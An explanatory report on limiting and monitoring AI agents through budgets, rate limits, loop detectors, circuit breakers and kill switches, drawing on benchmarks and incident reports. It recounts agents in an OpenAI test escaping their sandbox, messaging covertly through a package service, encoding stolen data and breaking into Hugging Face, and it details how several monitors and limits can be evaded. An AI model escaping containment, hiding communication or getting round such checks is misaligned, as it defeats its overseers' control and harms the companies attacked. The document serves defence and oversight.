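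A gateway reserves text tokens before each call to the model, records the actual use afterwards and returns any unused tokens. It also stops repeated calls that make no progress. If a subtask runs out of budget or the gateway detects a loop, the Host can try to continue from the last verified point, leaving out text it has isolated as suspect. All recovery attempts share a single pool of 10% of the task's total budget. A task gets at most three attempts, and nothing refills the pool, so an attacker cannot obtain more resources by causing more failures.

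The guarantee holds only if the Host and gateway are secure, the agent has no route around them, and the model provider counts text tokens correctly and enforces the maximum reply length. The company also needs reliable records that show whether each subtask is complete. These conditions suit a fixed business process better than an open-ended research task.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of mostly customer-service work. The comparison agent had the same subtasks but none of the defences. The table gives the results for one of two models, Qwen3.8-Flash, with each attack at its strongest.

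| Attack | Text tokens per task, undefended | Text tokens per task, defended | Change in task success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | None (76% for both) |
| Text that stays in the conversation | 274,700 | 212,800 | Down 14 points, from 57% to 43% |
| One oversized result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | Down 3 points |
| False timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | Up 5 points, from 43% to 48% |

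The defence had almost no downside on harmless tasks and cut text token use by 77% under the most expensive attack, but by only 5% against false errors. With 127 tasks, changes of a few points in success could be chance, but the 14-point loss under the strongest version of the attack is less likely to be. At lower strengths, the defended agent did as well as the undefended one or slightly better. One possible reason for the drop is that the strongest version strikes four times, while a task gets only three recovery attempts.

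The defence reduced token use in a similar pattern on the second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Under the strongest attacks, it cut text tokens from about 720,000 to 186,000 for the oversized result, from 221,000 to 189,000 for the persistent text and from 180,000 to 165,000 for the false errors. The defended agent also completed fewer tasks than the undefended one under the strongest persistent-text and false-error attacks.

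Across all strengths of each attack, recovery raised the Qwen agent's task completion rate from 21% to 58% under persistent text, from 23% to 64% under oversized results, and from 31% to 55% under false errors. A strict budget alone would therefore have limited resource use but let the attacker stop most of the work. The agent used less than 40% of the recovery pool on average.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the saving comes from the budgets. The system also limits the size of tool results and shortens the conversation between subtasks, and the recovery mechanism is the only part Chen and colleagues removed to measure its separate effect. A size limit might have stopped most of the damage from the 512 KiB result by itself. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so the results are little evidence of how the system would handle an attacker who learns the budgets and adapts to them.

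### GitHub's limits as a working example

GitHub, which hosts software projects, offers workflows in which an event such as a new bug report starts an AI agent. According to its *Rate Limiting Controls*, GitHub combines several limits to prevent runaway workflows.

| What GitHub limits | Setting |
|---|---|
| Time for the agent's part of a workflow | 20 minutes by default |
| Agent jobs at the same time | One for each AI engine |
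| Agents that a workflow may assign work to | One by default |
| Other workflows that a workflow may start | One by default |
| Gap between assignments to agents | 10 seconds, which users cannot switch off |
| Gap between workflow starts | 5 seconds, which users cannot switch off |
| Runs started by one user | Optional limit of 1 to 10 in a window of up to three hours |

Limiting each agent to one assignment prevents exponential growth. If every agent could start three more, the fifth round alone would add 243 agents instead of one. GitHub also ignores events its own automation account creates, so a workflow that opens a bug report cannot trigger itself again.

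Several of these limits can apply to the same work. GitHub's example allows a user five runs an hour. If each run takes the full 20 minutes on the same AI engine, the one-job-at-a-time rule allows only three an hour. The per-user limit matters more when runs are short or use different engines.

The agent has read-only access. A separate system makes any changes the agent requests, after checking them and applying the limits. Project owners can also require a person's approval for sensitive steps, which addresses harm from a single action.

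By default, the limit on runs doesn't apply to users with permission to change the project, including its administrators. This is a weakness because, although these are presumably the most trusted users, their accounts are also the most useful to a thief. A project owner can remove the exemptions by changing one setting. GitHub recommends starting with low limits and adjusting them after watching how often they cancel runs, but that guidance includes no figures on how many runaway workflows the limits have stopped.

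### Evidence on theft and sabotage

No published study appears to have measured how well an ordinary rate limit, which refills over time, contains theft or sabotage by a hijacked agent. *Bounded Autonomy* measured excess cost. Hossain and colleagues' review of agent security centres its list of open problems on containment.

Du and colleagues come closest with RATION, which combines cumulative caps with other controls. They tested agents that read text containing an attacker's instructions, and counted an attack as successful if the agent achieved the attacker's goal. They added the controls one at a time on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, and on the telecommunications part of DTap, another benchmark.

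| Controls in use | Successful attacks, DTap | Successful attacks, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Rules from the user's request for single actions, such as the permitted recipient | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Also totals from the request, such as at most three emails | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Also a list of the usual tools for the task | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Also caps on calls, data-changing actions and text tokens, based on past runs | 6.4% | 1.4% |

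Limits on totals, taken from the user's request, cut the attack success rate by 13.3 percentage points on AgentDyn but by only 2.5 on DTap. Caps based on past runs cut it by another 4.5 points on AgentDyn and had no effect on DTap. These caps also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack on AgentDyn from 63.6% to 57.3%. Rules for single actions accounted for most of the reduction in attacks in both tests. However, each control's measured effect depends on the order in which the controls were added, because a control added last can stop only the attacks that the others missed.

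The caps based on past runs are also flexible. When an agent reaches one, RATION holds the action, prompts the agent to reconsider and raises the cap by half. A cap of 20 calls becomes 30 and then 45, so a persistent agent can continue. The totals from the user's request are firm, but neither kind of limit depends on time, so the experiment doesn't test the bound *b* + *rt*. It measures only whether attacks succeeded, not how much they took or destroyed.

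*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that limited an agent to three, five or seven turns. The 20 test scenarios included attempts to steal files and delete data. Rashidi concludes that the cap made no difference, but a diagram in the paper shows attacks succeeding 10% of the time with three turns and 65% with five or seven. This contradiction makes the result poor evidence either way. Each legitimate task also took three tool calls, so a cap low enough to stop the attacks might have left the agent almost no room for its normal work.

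## Using a limit as an alarm, and what happens after it trips

An agent that keeps hitting its limits is behaving unusually, so the software that enforces the limits can also raise an alarm. The operator has to decide in advance how to respond, because stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause harm.

### The virus throttle

The idea comes from a defence against computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson observed that an infected computer tries to connect to many different machines as fast as it can, while an uninfected one makes fewer connections and often returns to machines it contacted recently. Theory and simulations supported his first version of the throttle. Twycross and Williamson then built it and tested it on real worms in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (2003).

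The throttle keeps a list of up to five recent contacts and handles connection requests as follows:

1. If the destination is on the list, the request passes immediately.
2. If the destination is new and the list has a free place, the throttle adds it and lets the request pass.
3. If the list is full, the request waits in a queue.
4. Once a second, the throttle releases the oldest request in the queue, with any others for the same destination, and that destination replaces the oldest one on the list. If nothing is waiting and the list is full, the throttle drops the oldest entry to make room for one new contact.
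5. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all further connections.

Someone who opens several new websites at once waits a few seconds at most. A worm that tries *v* new machines a second adds a net *v* − 1 attempts a second to the queue, which fills in about 100/(*v* − 1) seconds. At 20 attempts a second, this gives 5.3 seconds, close to the 5.44 that Twycross and Williamson measured.

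| Program | Attempts per second | Time until blocked | Connections let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 20 | 5.44 seconds | 5 |
| Test worm | 60 | 1.37 seconds | 1 |
| Test worm | 200 | 0.02 seconds | 0 |
| Nimda, a real worm | 120 | 0.25 seconds | 1 |
| SQLSlammer, a real worm | 850 | 0.02 seconds | 0 |

The fastest test worms filled the queue sooner than the formula predicts, probably because they sent requests in bursts. The paper also gives inconsistent speeds for Nimda, about 200 attempts a second in the text and 120 in the results.

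The throttle stops a worm from leaving a machine but not from arriving, so its effect on a network depends on how many machines have a throttle. On a test network of 16 machines, Nimda infected all of them in just over 20 minutes when none had a throttle. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines did not slow the worm. With throttles on three quarters, it reached only about half the machines in the same time and had still not infected all 16 after 70 minutes. With throttles on every machine, it did not spread at all.

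False alarms appeared to be rare. Researchers who used the throttle on their own computers reported no problems, and a simulation using recorded traffic from the company's network produced no false alarms. Twycross and Williamson described these results as preliminary. Bursts of harmless connections can also fill the queue, and later work proposed smoothing the queue's length over time to reduce the false alarms they cause.

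### Why worms were an easier target than agents

A worm has to contact new machines at a high rate to spread fast. One that tries one new machine per second would never fill the queue and could still contact 86,400 a day, but its slower spread would give people more time to respond. An attacker who controls an agent may need to send only one email, so slowing down would hinder the attacker very little.

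The throttle also suits agents less well because it relies on people mostly returning to the same machines. The support agent writes to new customers all day, and a research agent that opens 120 new websites at the start of a task would immediately fill a 100-place queue, although nothing is wrong.

The method could still work for some tools. Williamson later extended it to email viruses, which send messages to many addresses and much faster than people do. Suppose the support agent's mail system accepts every message but releases only one to a new recipient every two minutes, and raises an alarm when ten are waiting. The agent normally sends one email every five minutes, so its messages rarely wait. If an attacker makes it write to 500 customers at once, the alarm goes off at about the eleventh message, when only one or two have gone out.

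This works only if the mail system accepts messages for later delivery. A worm doesn't wait for one connection before trying the next, but many agents wait for the result of each call before making another. If the gateway holds such an agent's calls, the queue never contains more than one call, however badly the agent is behaving.

### The signals a limiter produces

Refused calls are the easiest signal to collect. The support agent's bucket holds 20 permits and refills at 2 a minute, so a run of complaints may cause two refusals by the third session. A hijacked agent that attempts five reads a second would have at least 278 of its 300 attempts refused in the first minute. An alarm at 50 refusals a minute would easily separate these two cases, while an alarm on the first refusal would go off for both.

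If the gateway holds calls instead of refusing them, waiting time is more informative than queue length. An agent that makes one call at a time waits up to 30 seconds for each read when its bucket is empty. An operator could record how much of each session the agent spends waiting and compare it with past sessions.

The share of the budget used is more informative when the operator compares it with progress. The support agent normally reads 8 records before it updates a ticket. If it has used 20 of its 25 permitted reads and the ticket is unchanged, it may be stuck or collecting data for someone else. The evidence of progress should come from the ticket system, because a compromised agent can claim progress it hasn't made. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer systems, similarly stops an agent when a change fails to improve the signal that prompted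 the repair, such as an error rate.

A sudden increase in the text an agent sends to the model can reveal a problem before the total budget runs out. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) compares the input at each turn with the input at the previous turn. Its rule triggers if the increase exceeds a fixed number of text tokens, or if it is large relative to the first turn and also exceeds a minimum. The minimum prevents an increase from 50 tokens to 200 from raising an alarm. The paper also tests fixed limits. Its strictest setting allows ten tool calls in total, but the support agent usually makes 12, so an alarm at that level would go off in most ordinary sessions.

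Repeated identical calls are another signal, and developers of coding agents already check for them.

### Loop detection in a coding agent

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a "stuck detector" that is on by default. It checks everything since the user's last message for five patterns.

| Pattern | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The same action gives the same result | 4 times |
| The same action gives an error | 3 times |
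| The agent sends messages without user input or progress | 3 in a row |
| Two actions and their results alternate | 6 cycles |
| The conversation exceeds what the model can read | Repeated errors, with no number in the documentation |

The detector compares the content of events, ignoring their times and identifiers, and can stop the agent automatically. In the demonstration, a user asks the agent to list the files in a folder five times, and the detector flags the conversation after the fourth. The agent is doing what the user asked, so the example also shows how a false alarm can arise.

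According to the documentation, two actions match only if the agent's stated reasoning also matches. An agent that repeats a command but explains it differently each time might therefore avoid detection. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests comparing embeddings of consecutive actions and treating a similarity above 0.95 as a likely loop. That would catch reworded repetitions, but could also flag an agent correctly editing 20 similar files.

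Developers intervene at different points. In koda-core, part of another coding agent, detection triggers after five identical calls in a row, a number its developers chose to match Google's Gemini CLI. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* describes a detector that warns at 10 repetitions, blocks at 20 and has a global circuit breaker at 30. The detector blocks ordinary repeated calls only if their results are also identical, so an agent can keep checking a job whose status is changing. It is off by default, and OpenClaw advises turning it on for smaller models because the most capable ones rarely need it. Neither OpenHands nor OpenClaw gives a false positive rate for its thresholds.

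An unnecessary stop can make people abandon a tool. In *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes*, a discussion on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reported that loop detection had begun to stop Gemini models after 10 to 30 seconds, when they had previously run for three or four minutes. The user stopped using those models. Nobody in the discussion established whether the agent had been looping.

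Developers can find some loops before an agent runs. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches source code for loops that can repeat costly actions without an effective limit. The program reported 74 possible cases in 6,549 agent projects, and manual review confirmed 68 of them across 47 projects. In one confirmed case, the software called the model again whenever the model's last reply requested a tool. A command that appeared to end the main loop ended only a smaller loop inside it, so when the main loop stopped depended entirely on the model's replies.

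Those 47 projects are only 0.7% of the total, but this is a minimum because Hou and colleagues looked only for loops visible in the code's structure. They excluded agents that repeat themselves because the model fails to detect a lack of progress. Their findings also show that a limit somewhere in the code is not enough, because the repeated path may never pass through it.

### Circuit breakers

In ordinary software, a circuit breaker stops a program from repeatedly calling a failing service. It has three states. While it is closed, calls pass through and the breaker counts failures. If failures reach a threshold, the breaker opens and refuses all calls for a set time. It then becomes half-open and lets a few test calls through. It closes again if they succeed and reopens if they fail.

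Suppose the shop's ticket system starts to fail. A breaker could open when half of the support agent's recent calls have failed, wait 30 seconds and then let one update through. This gives the ticket system time to recover, and nobody has to restart the agent.

Automatic recovery is much less suitable for a compromised agent, because the attacker's text is still in the conversation after 30 seconds and the agent may behave normally during the test calls. The breaker in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* therefore passes the problem to a person when it opens. Its triggers include repeated policy refusals and repeated failed repairs of the same object. For the support agent, recovery might mean starting a new session without the suspect text.

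A breaker that counts only errors will also miss a loop in which every call succeeds. *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a post on a Google developer forum, describes an agent that kept calling a tool successfully, in some cases for 37 hours. The user reported that 83 calls to the model in one day cost more than £400, so a cap of 100 calls would not have tripped. The account is unverified, but it shows why a breaker should also track cost and progress.

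A breaker that reacts to a completed call cannot prevent the harm from that call. The cost breakers in *Persistent Billable State*, set at 5, 10 and 50 cents, stop later calls but cannot limit the cost of the one that crosses the threshold. *Agent Contracts* describes the same weakness in budgets. Reserving the cost before each call, as described earlier, can fix this weakness.

### When a refusal causes more calls

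A refused call can make an agent try again. The software around the model may retry automatically, and the model may then request the same call again when it gets the error. If the software makes four attempts for each request and the model makes five requests, the gateway receives 20 calls instead of one.

Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, give a formula for the expected number of attempts when each fails with probability *p* and the software retries up to *n* times:

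attempts = 1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ⁿ = (1 − *p*ⁿ⁺¹)/(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 3, each request produces 1.9 attempts on average. If three services call one another in a chain and each follows this policy, the last may receive up to 6.6 times its normal traffic.

Mehan and Saluja tested retries in a simulated chain of five services. When 60% of requests failed at each of three services, 55.4% of requests succeeded with retries turned off and 41.5% with standard retries, because the extra attempts competed with new requests. Retries raised traffic by 34%, far less than the tenfold increase the formula predicts for this case, because full queues discarded many requests. A circuit breaker that opened for 30 seconds when the failure rate reached 50% kept traffic close to normal. The simulation contained no AI agents, so it omits the further requests a model might make.

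The same thing happened with real AI services in *ContinuityBench* (2026). When the main model provider failed, 100 requests moved at once to a backup that accepted only 15 a minute. The software retried refused requests every two seconds. If it keeps retrying the other 85 at that pace, the backup receives about 2,550 requests a minute, 170 times its limit. The retries prevented the limit from resetting, and the software handling the requests crashed. *FailureAtlas* (2026) lists this as a general type of failure, but its evidence comes from the same ContinuityBench tests.

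Retries are especially expensive for agents because each one the model requests adds a step to the conversation. In the earlier cost example, 12 pointless retries would increase the steps from 12 to 24 and almost quadruple the input.

*FailureAtlas* recommends exponential backoff with jitter, which means doubling the wait after each failure, for example from one second to two and then four, and adding a random amount so that agents don't all retry together. Mehan and Saluja found 113 retry settings in 23 popular Python projects, and only one of those settings randomised the delay.

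Backoff doesn't help if the model keeps making new requests. OpenRouter's software lets developers choose what happens when an agent repeats itself. The company warns that blocking a call without stopping the agent can let a model retry forever, unless another stopping rule applies. The gateway should therefore count refused attempts against a separate, low limit, and end or pause the session when the agent reaches it. It can also tell the agent when to try again, but this works only if the agent complies.

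### Choosing a response

An operator can respond to an alarm in several ways. The table compares the harm that each response leaves possible with the disruption it causes if the alarm was false.

| Response | Harm still possible | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | Anything the agent can do until someone reads the log | A reviewer's time |
| Slow the agent down | One harmful action, or gradual theft | Delays, and timeouts that may cause retries |
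| Withdraw some tools | Misuse of the remaining tools | Failed tasks, or clumsy attempts to manage without the tool |
| Pause for a person | Actions already taken, or one that the person wrongly approves | Work waits, and its data may become outdated |
| Revoke credentials | Use of stolen data or of other credentials | Everything that shares the credential stops, perhaps mid-task |
| Terminate the agent | Sub-agents or scheduled jobs that keep running | Lost progress and half-finished work |

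Stopping an agent partway through a task can be worse than if it had never started. Suppose the gateway terminates the support agent after it issues a refund but before it updates the ticket. A new session finds the ticket unchanged and issues a second refund. The shop could prevent this by giving each refund a reference tied to the ticket and having the payment system reject duplicates. Pausing the agent between complete steps would also help, but a person would need to respond before the customer gives up.

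The right response depends on the likely cause. For a loop, *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests telling the agent that it is repeating itself, blocking the repeated action for one step, or returning to a saved point before the loop began. OpenRouter can also run the next turn on a stronger model. These are easy ways to help a runaway agent, but a message to the agent is a weak defence when it is already following an attacker's instructions.

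The response to an alarm also depends on what the agent could do next. Under the rules in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, agents can read data in live systems without approval, need approval to make changes, and may not delete anything. In test systems, where mistakes matter less, they can delete things with approval. An operator could make the same distinction after an alarm, letting the support agent keep its search tool while a person decides whether it may send email.

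*The Controllability Trap* (2026), which concerns military agents, proposes a pause based on accumulated harm. Each action gets a score from 0 to 1 for how irreversible it is. When the total reaches a budget set by the commander, the agent must stop until a person authorises it to continue. The pause therefore comes after many slightly irreversible actions or a few highly irreversible ones, even if none looked unusual.

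For large groups of agents, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers that first limit individual fast-moving agents and can go as far as pausing all non-essential activity. One possible trigger is a sudden rise in transactions between agents. A system-wide pause would contain an attack that spreads between agents, but a false alarm would interrupt everyone's work at once.

Severe responses need more reliable alarms. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that circuit breakers keep services available but leave tasks unfinished, and that throttling and budgets need careful tuning. An alarm that is wrong nine times in ten may be good enough to slow the support agent for a minute, but terminating the agent at every alarm would leave many customers with unfinished requests.

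### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft's open-source toolkit combines limits, detection and termination. *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting*, a Microsoft tutorial for developers, divides agents into four privilege levels called rings. Each agent has a token bucket whose settings depend on its ring.

| Ring | Permits refilled per second | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0, core infrastructure | 100 | 200 |
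| 1, highly trusted agents | 50 | 100 |
| 2, most agents | 20 | 40 |
| 3, new or untrusted agents | 5 | 10 |

A separate detector looks for agents that call tools too fast or try to use tools in a more privileged ring:

score = (actual call rate/expected call rate) × max(*d*, 1)

Here *d* is the number of rings between the agent and the more privileged tool it calls. An agent in ring 3 that calls a ring 0 tool at twice the expected rate scores 2 × 3 = 6. A score of 10 or more trips a circuit breaker, which blocks the agent until an operator resets the breaker. The breaker has no half-open state, and a manual reset suits a suspected attack better than automatic recovery would.

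The kill switch terminates an agent and records the time and the reason. According to the tutorial, it also rolls back unfinished steps. In the example, these include deploying software to a test system. However, the code passes only the names of the steps to the kill switch and doesn't show how to undo them. Sent emails and disclosed data can't be rolled back.

The tutorial connects these parts in a sample program. For each call, the program first checks whether the breaker has tripped, and kills the agent if it has. It then applies the rate limit, and kills an agent whose calls it has refused more than ten times. Only calls that pass the limit reach the detector, and the program also kills the agent if the detector's score is 10 or more. Finally, it checks whether the agent has enough privilege for the tool.

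Because refused calls never reach the detector, the rate limit can hide the behaviour that the detector is meant to find. In the sample, the expected rate is 10 calls a second, measured over 60 seconds. In that time, a ring 2 agent can get at most 40 + 20 × 60 = 1,240 calls through, or 20.7 a second. At that rate, the published formula gives a score of about 2.1 for tools in the agent's own ring and 4.1 for ring 0 tools. The highest possible scores for agents in rings 1 and 3 are about 5.2 and 1.6. None of these agents could trip the breaker, however many calls they attempted. Recording each call before applying the limit would fix this.

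The rule about refusals can still stop a fast agent, but it may also stop a harmless one. If a ring 3 agent sends 21 calls at once, the program accepts ten and refuses eleven, and the eleventh refusal kills the agent. An automatic retry during a busy moment could have the same result.

Adding the tutorial's outer rate limiter creates the opposite problem. It allows each agent 10 calls a second with a capacity of 20, half the inner limit for ring 2. A ring 2 agent therefore never reaches the inner limit, and calls the outer limiter rejects don't count towards the ten that would kill the agent. The outer limiter also identifies each agent by a label in the agent's request. Unless other software verifies that label, a compromised agent could change it and receive a full bucket.

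These faults are in the sample settings, which an operator can change. The tutorial's examples check basic behaviour, such as refusing a third call when the capacity is two. Microsoft gives no figures there for how many compromised or runaway agents the combined system stops, how quickly, or how often it kills harmless ones. Before relying on the system, an operator could have a test agent exceed each limit, check which part of the system responds, and then look for any work left half done.

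## What published agent incidents show

Incident reports are the best evidence of what people notice in practice when an agent misbehaves, how long it takes them and what they do next. This is because a company, unlike researchers testing a detector, usually doesn't know in advance which sessions are bad. The most detailed reports concern a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

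### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It turned off several safeguards that its products have and ran each agent in a sandbox without direct internet access. The agents found a way to send one another messages, reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. No attacker was steering them, so they were runaway agents, but to Hugging Face they were intruders like any others.

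*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' messages and reasoning. The study, conducted for METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to a shared message board between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

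That is an average of about 58 messages and files per agent over five days, which a per-agent cap might well have allowed. But the total was already large within a few hours of the first message, when more than 50 agents had joined the board and sent over a thousand messages.

Agents that are supposed to work separately should send each other no messages, so even the first message was an anomaly. But the agents sent these messages through an internal service for installing software packages, using permissions they had for their ordinary work. A simple count of requests would have shown only that the service was busy. Monitoring software would have had to check the type or content of the requests to recognise a conversation.

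Many agents also shared a credential for the package service until OpenAI began removing it from new work on 5 July. A limit on that credential would have applied to all of them together, and a baseline would have mixed their behaviour, as in the earlier example of the invoice and research agents. Neither investigation tested whether comparing agents with their peers would have helped, but it might have, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and only a small minority used the board.

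OpenAI's findings are also relevant to cumulative budgets. No model had ever solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. A smaller budget for each task might therefore have ended some runs before the agents started looking for other routes, but OpenAI doesn't claim that this would have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI had allowed long runs to measure the most its models could do.

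### The pace of the intrusion

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary, which counts about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, an average of 2.7 a minute. The invented support agent makes 12 calls every five minutes on an ordinary day, or 2.4 a minute.

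A consultancy's summary, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), gives the figures for each day.

| Day | Recovered actions | Average per minute over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 2.6 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 0.8 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 5.3 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 2.7 |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 0.8 |

Short bursts do not show up in the averages, and the totals include preparations on other companies' systems that Hugging Face could not have counted at the time. Even so, the figures show that an intrusion by a large group of agents does not have to involve an extraordinary number of actions. Whether 7,677 actions in a day is unusual depends on the system and on how many of them pass through any one part of it.

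A warning would have been most useful on 10 July, the day before the break-in, but the count was low that day too, at less than a third of the previous day's. According to OpenAI, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials that day and shared them on the message board. Early on 11 July, the agents obtained credentials from Hugging Face's own production systems. Once they could run commands there, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator access to several groups of servers. An alarm based on daily totals could have gone off only after much of this had happened.

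### Four warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to discover what its agents were doing. The table combines its technical report with OpenAI's online timeline of the incident.

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the 5 July alert did not know how significant this was |
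| 27 June | A security tool reported a scan of the internal network | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after heavy agent activity made the package service unavailable | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, shut it down and rebuilt it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual calls to systems that manage identities | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July |

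*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. On 27 June, the alarm worked and staff identified the right test, but they decided to let the test continue. They might have made the same decision with a more sensitive detector.

The 4 July outage is the closest case in these reports to an agent hitting a limit. The agents' heavy use overwhelmed the service, and staff investigating the outage discovered a security problem. OpenAI describes no rate limit for individual agents. Such a limit might have drawn attention to the activity sooner, but no investigator has claimed or tested this.

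The alert on 19 July came from later activity on OpenAI's own systems, not from the intrusion at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed that intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved, nine days after they had first broken in.

OpenAI now plans to monitor traffic volume on approved network connections and to install sensors that look for anomalies on individual machines. It also uses the term "monitoring baseline" to mean the minimum monitoring that every research system must have, not a profile of normal behaviour. Security specialists have reached a similar view about volume. One of them, writing for the training organisation SANS, says the post-mortem they wrote covers detection tuned for parallel, bursty agent activity.

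The change in how OpenAI responds to alerts may matter as much as the new detectors. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. That rule might have stopped the test on 27 June, but only if the alert had counted as serious.

### What Hugging Face's detector caught

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an anomaly detection system in which a language model sorts security signals, much like the two-stage screening described earlier. Several signals together revealed the intrusion. The system monitored Hugging Face's own infrastructure, and the company did not yet know whose agents were attacking, so it could not have compared those agents with their past behaviour.

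The detection was useful but not quick. The last recovered action came on the afternoon of 13 July, about 58 hours after the agents first obtained credentials from the production systems. The security team had already cut off network access by then. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

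According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools reacted during the attack, but nothing combined their signals or raised the priority of the alerts as it should have. Hugging Face says that combining signals exposed the attack, so the two accounts are consistent only if the signals were combined late. Hugging Face does not report how many false alarms the system normally raises or how many real signals the language model dismissed, so the incident is one successful detection with an unknown error rate.

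The agents also encoded much of what they sent, which makes content checks less reliable. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after decoding the traffic, and a gateway searching for recognisable passwords would have had the same difficulty. The agents communicated through well-known public services, which an alarm based on a website's reputation would not flag.

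### Attacks that used Anthropic's models

In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported on an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the agent carried out 80% to 90% of the work, sending thousands of requests at its peak, often several a second. Anthropic itself detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days investigating it, banning accounts as it identified them.

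No person could work at that speed, but an honest customer's coding agent may. Speed alone is therefore much better evidence that software is acting than that the software is doing something wrong. Per-account baselines would also have been contaminated if the group had used its accounts for attacks from the start.

Anthropic's other case involved no misbehaving agents, but it shows how attackers can spread their activity across many identities. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on its model's answers. This technique, called distillation, is common and often legitimate, but Anthropic says these campaigns broke its terms. They produced over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. A per-account limit that looks strict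 could therefore leave most of such a campaign untouched.

The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a single network ran more than 20,000 of these accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. The network also mixed its traffic with unrelated customers' requests, which made each account's profile look more ordinary. In response, Anthropic said it had built classifiers and behavioural fingerprinting systems to recognise patterns typical of distillation.

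Fingerprinting here means looking for behaviour that many accounts share, rather than a change in how one agent behaves. It is suited to detecting attackers who abandon accounts and open new ones, because a new account has no history but may still behave like the last one. The reported numbers describe the campaigns, not how many of these accounts the fingerprints catch or how many honest customers they flag.

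### Cases with little to count

In the *Bounded Loops* case of the deleted database, by contrast, the agent needed very few commands to delete the data, and the user, not a monitoring system, discovered the loss. A rate limit on all the agent's commands would have had very few to count. A separate limit of zero deletions would have addressed the right action, but no investigator has tested what it would have changed in this case.

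The UK AI Security Institute found a similar pattern in tests. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), or about two per affected run. Two extra actions in a run of 100 would be well within normal variation. A detector would need to recognise what the actions did, or that the agent had no permission to take them.

Problems can also go unnoticed for a long time. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, but the company learned of it only in August.

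The independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found another early warning. OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts by 13 May and used them to send unusually formatted files, according to Reuters reporting in The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. He and other researchers thought the agents were looking for a way in, but found no evidence that the agents got in. OpenAI had disclosed part of this activity in August, but the researchers said the probing went further than its report described.

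### High-volume and low-volume cases compared

The table groups the cases by how much activity there was to count. The last column describes what someone already monitoring the published numbers might have seen in them. It does not imply that an alarm would have prevented the harm.

| Volume | Case | Activity | Who noticed | What a count might have shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | OpenAI agents' message board, July 2026 | Over 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents | OpenAI, about 11 days after the board began | A very large total, but only about 58 per agent |
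| High | Intrusion into Hugging Face, July 2026 | About 17,600 recovered actions in four and a half days | Hugging Face, within about 58 hours of losing its first production credentials | A clear peak, but on the day of the break-in |
| High | GTG-1002 espionage, 2025 | Thousands of requests, often several a second | Anthropic | A speed that honest agents can also reach |
| High | Distillation campaigns, reported in 2026 | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts | Anthropic | A very large total, but only about 670 per account |
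| Low | Deleted database, July 2025 | Very few commands | The user | Almost nothing |
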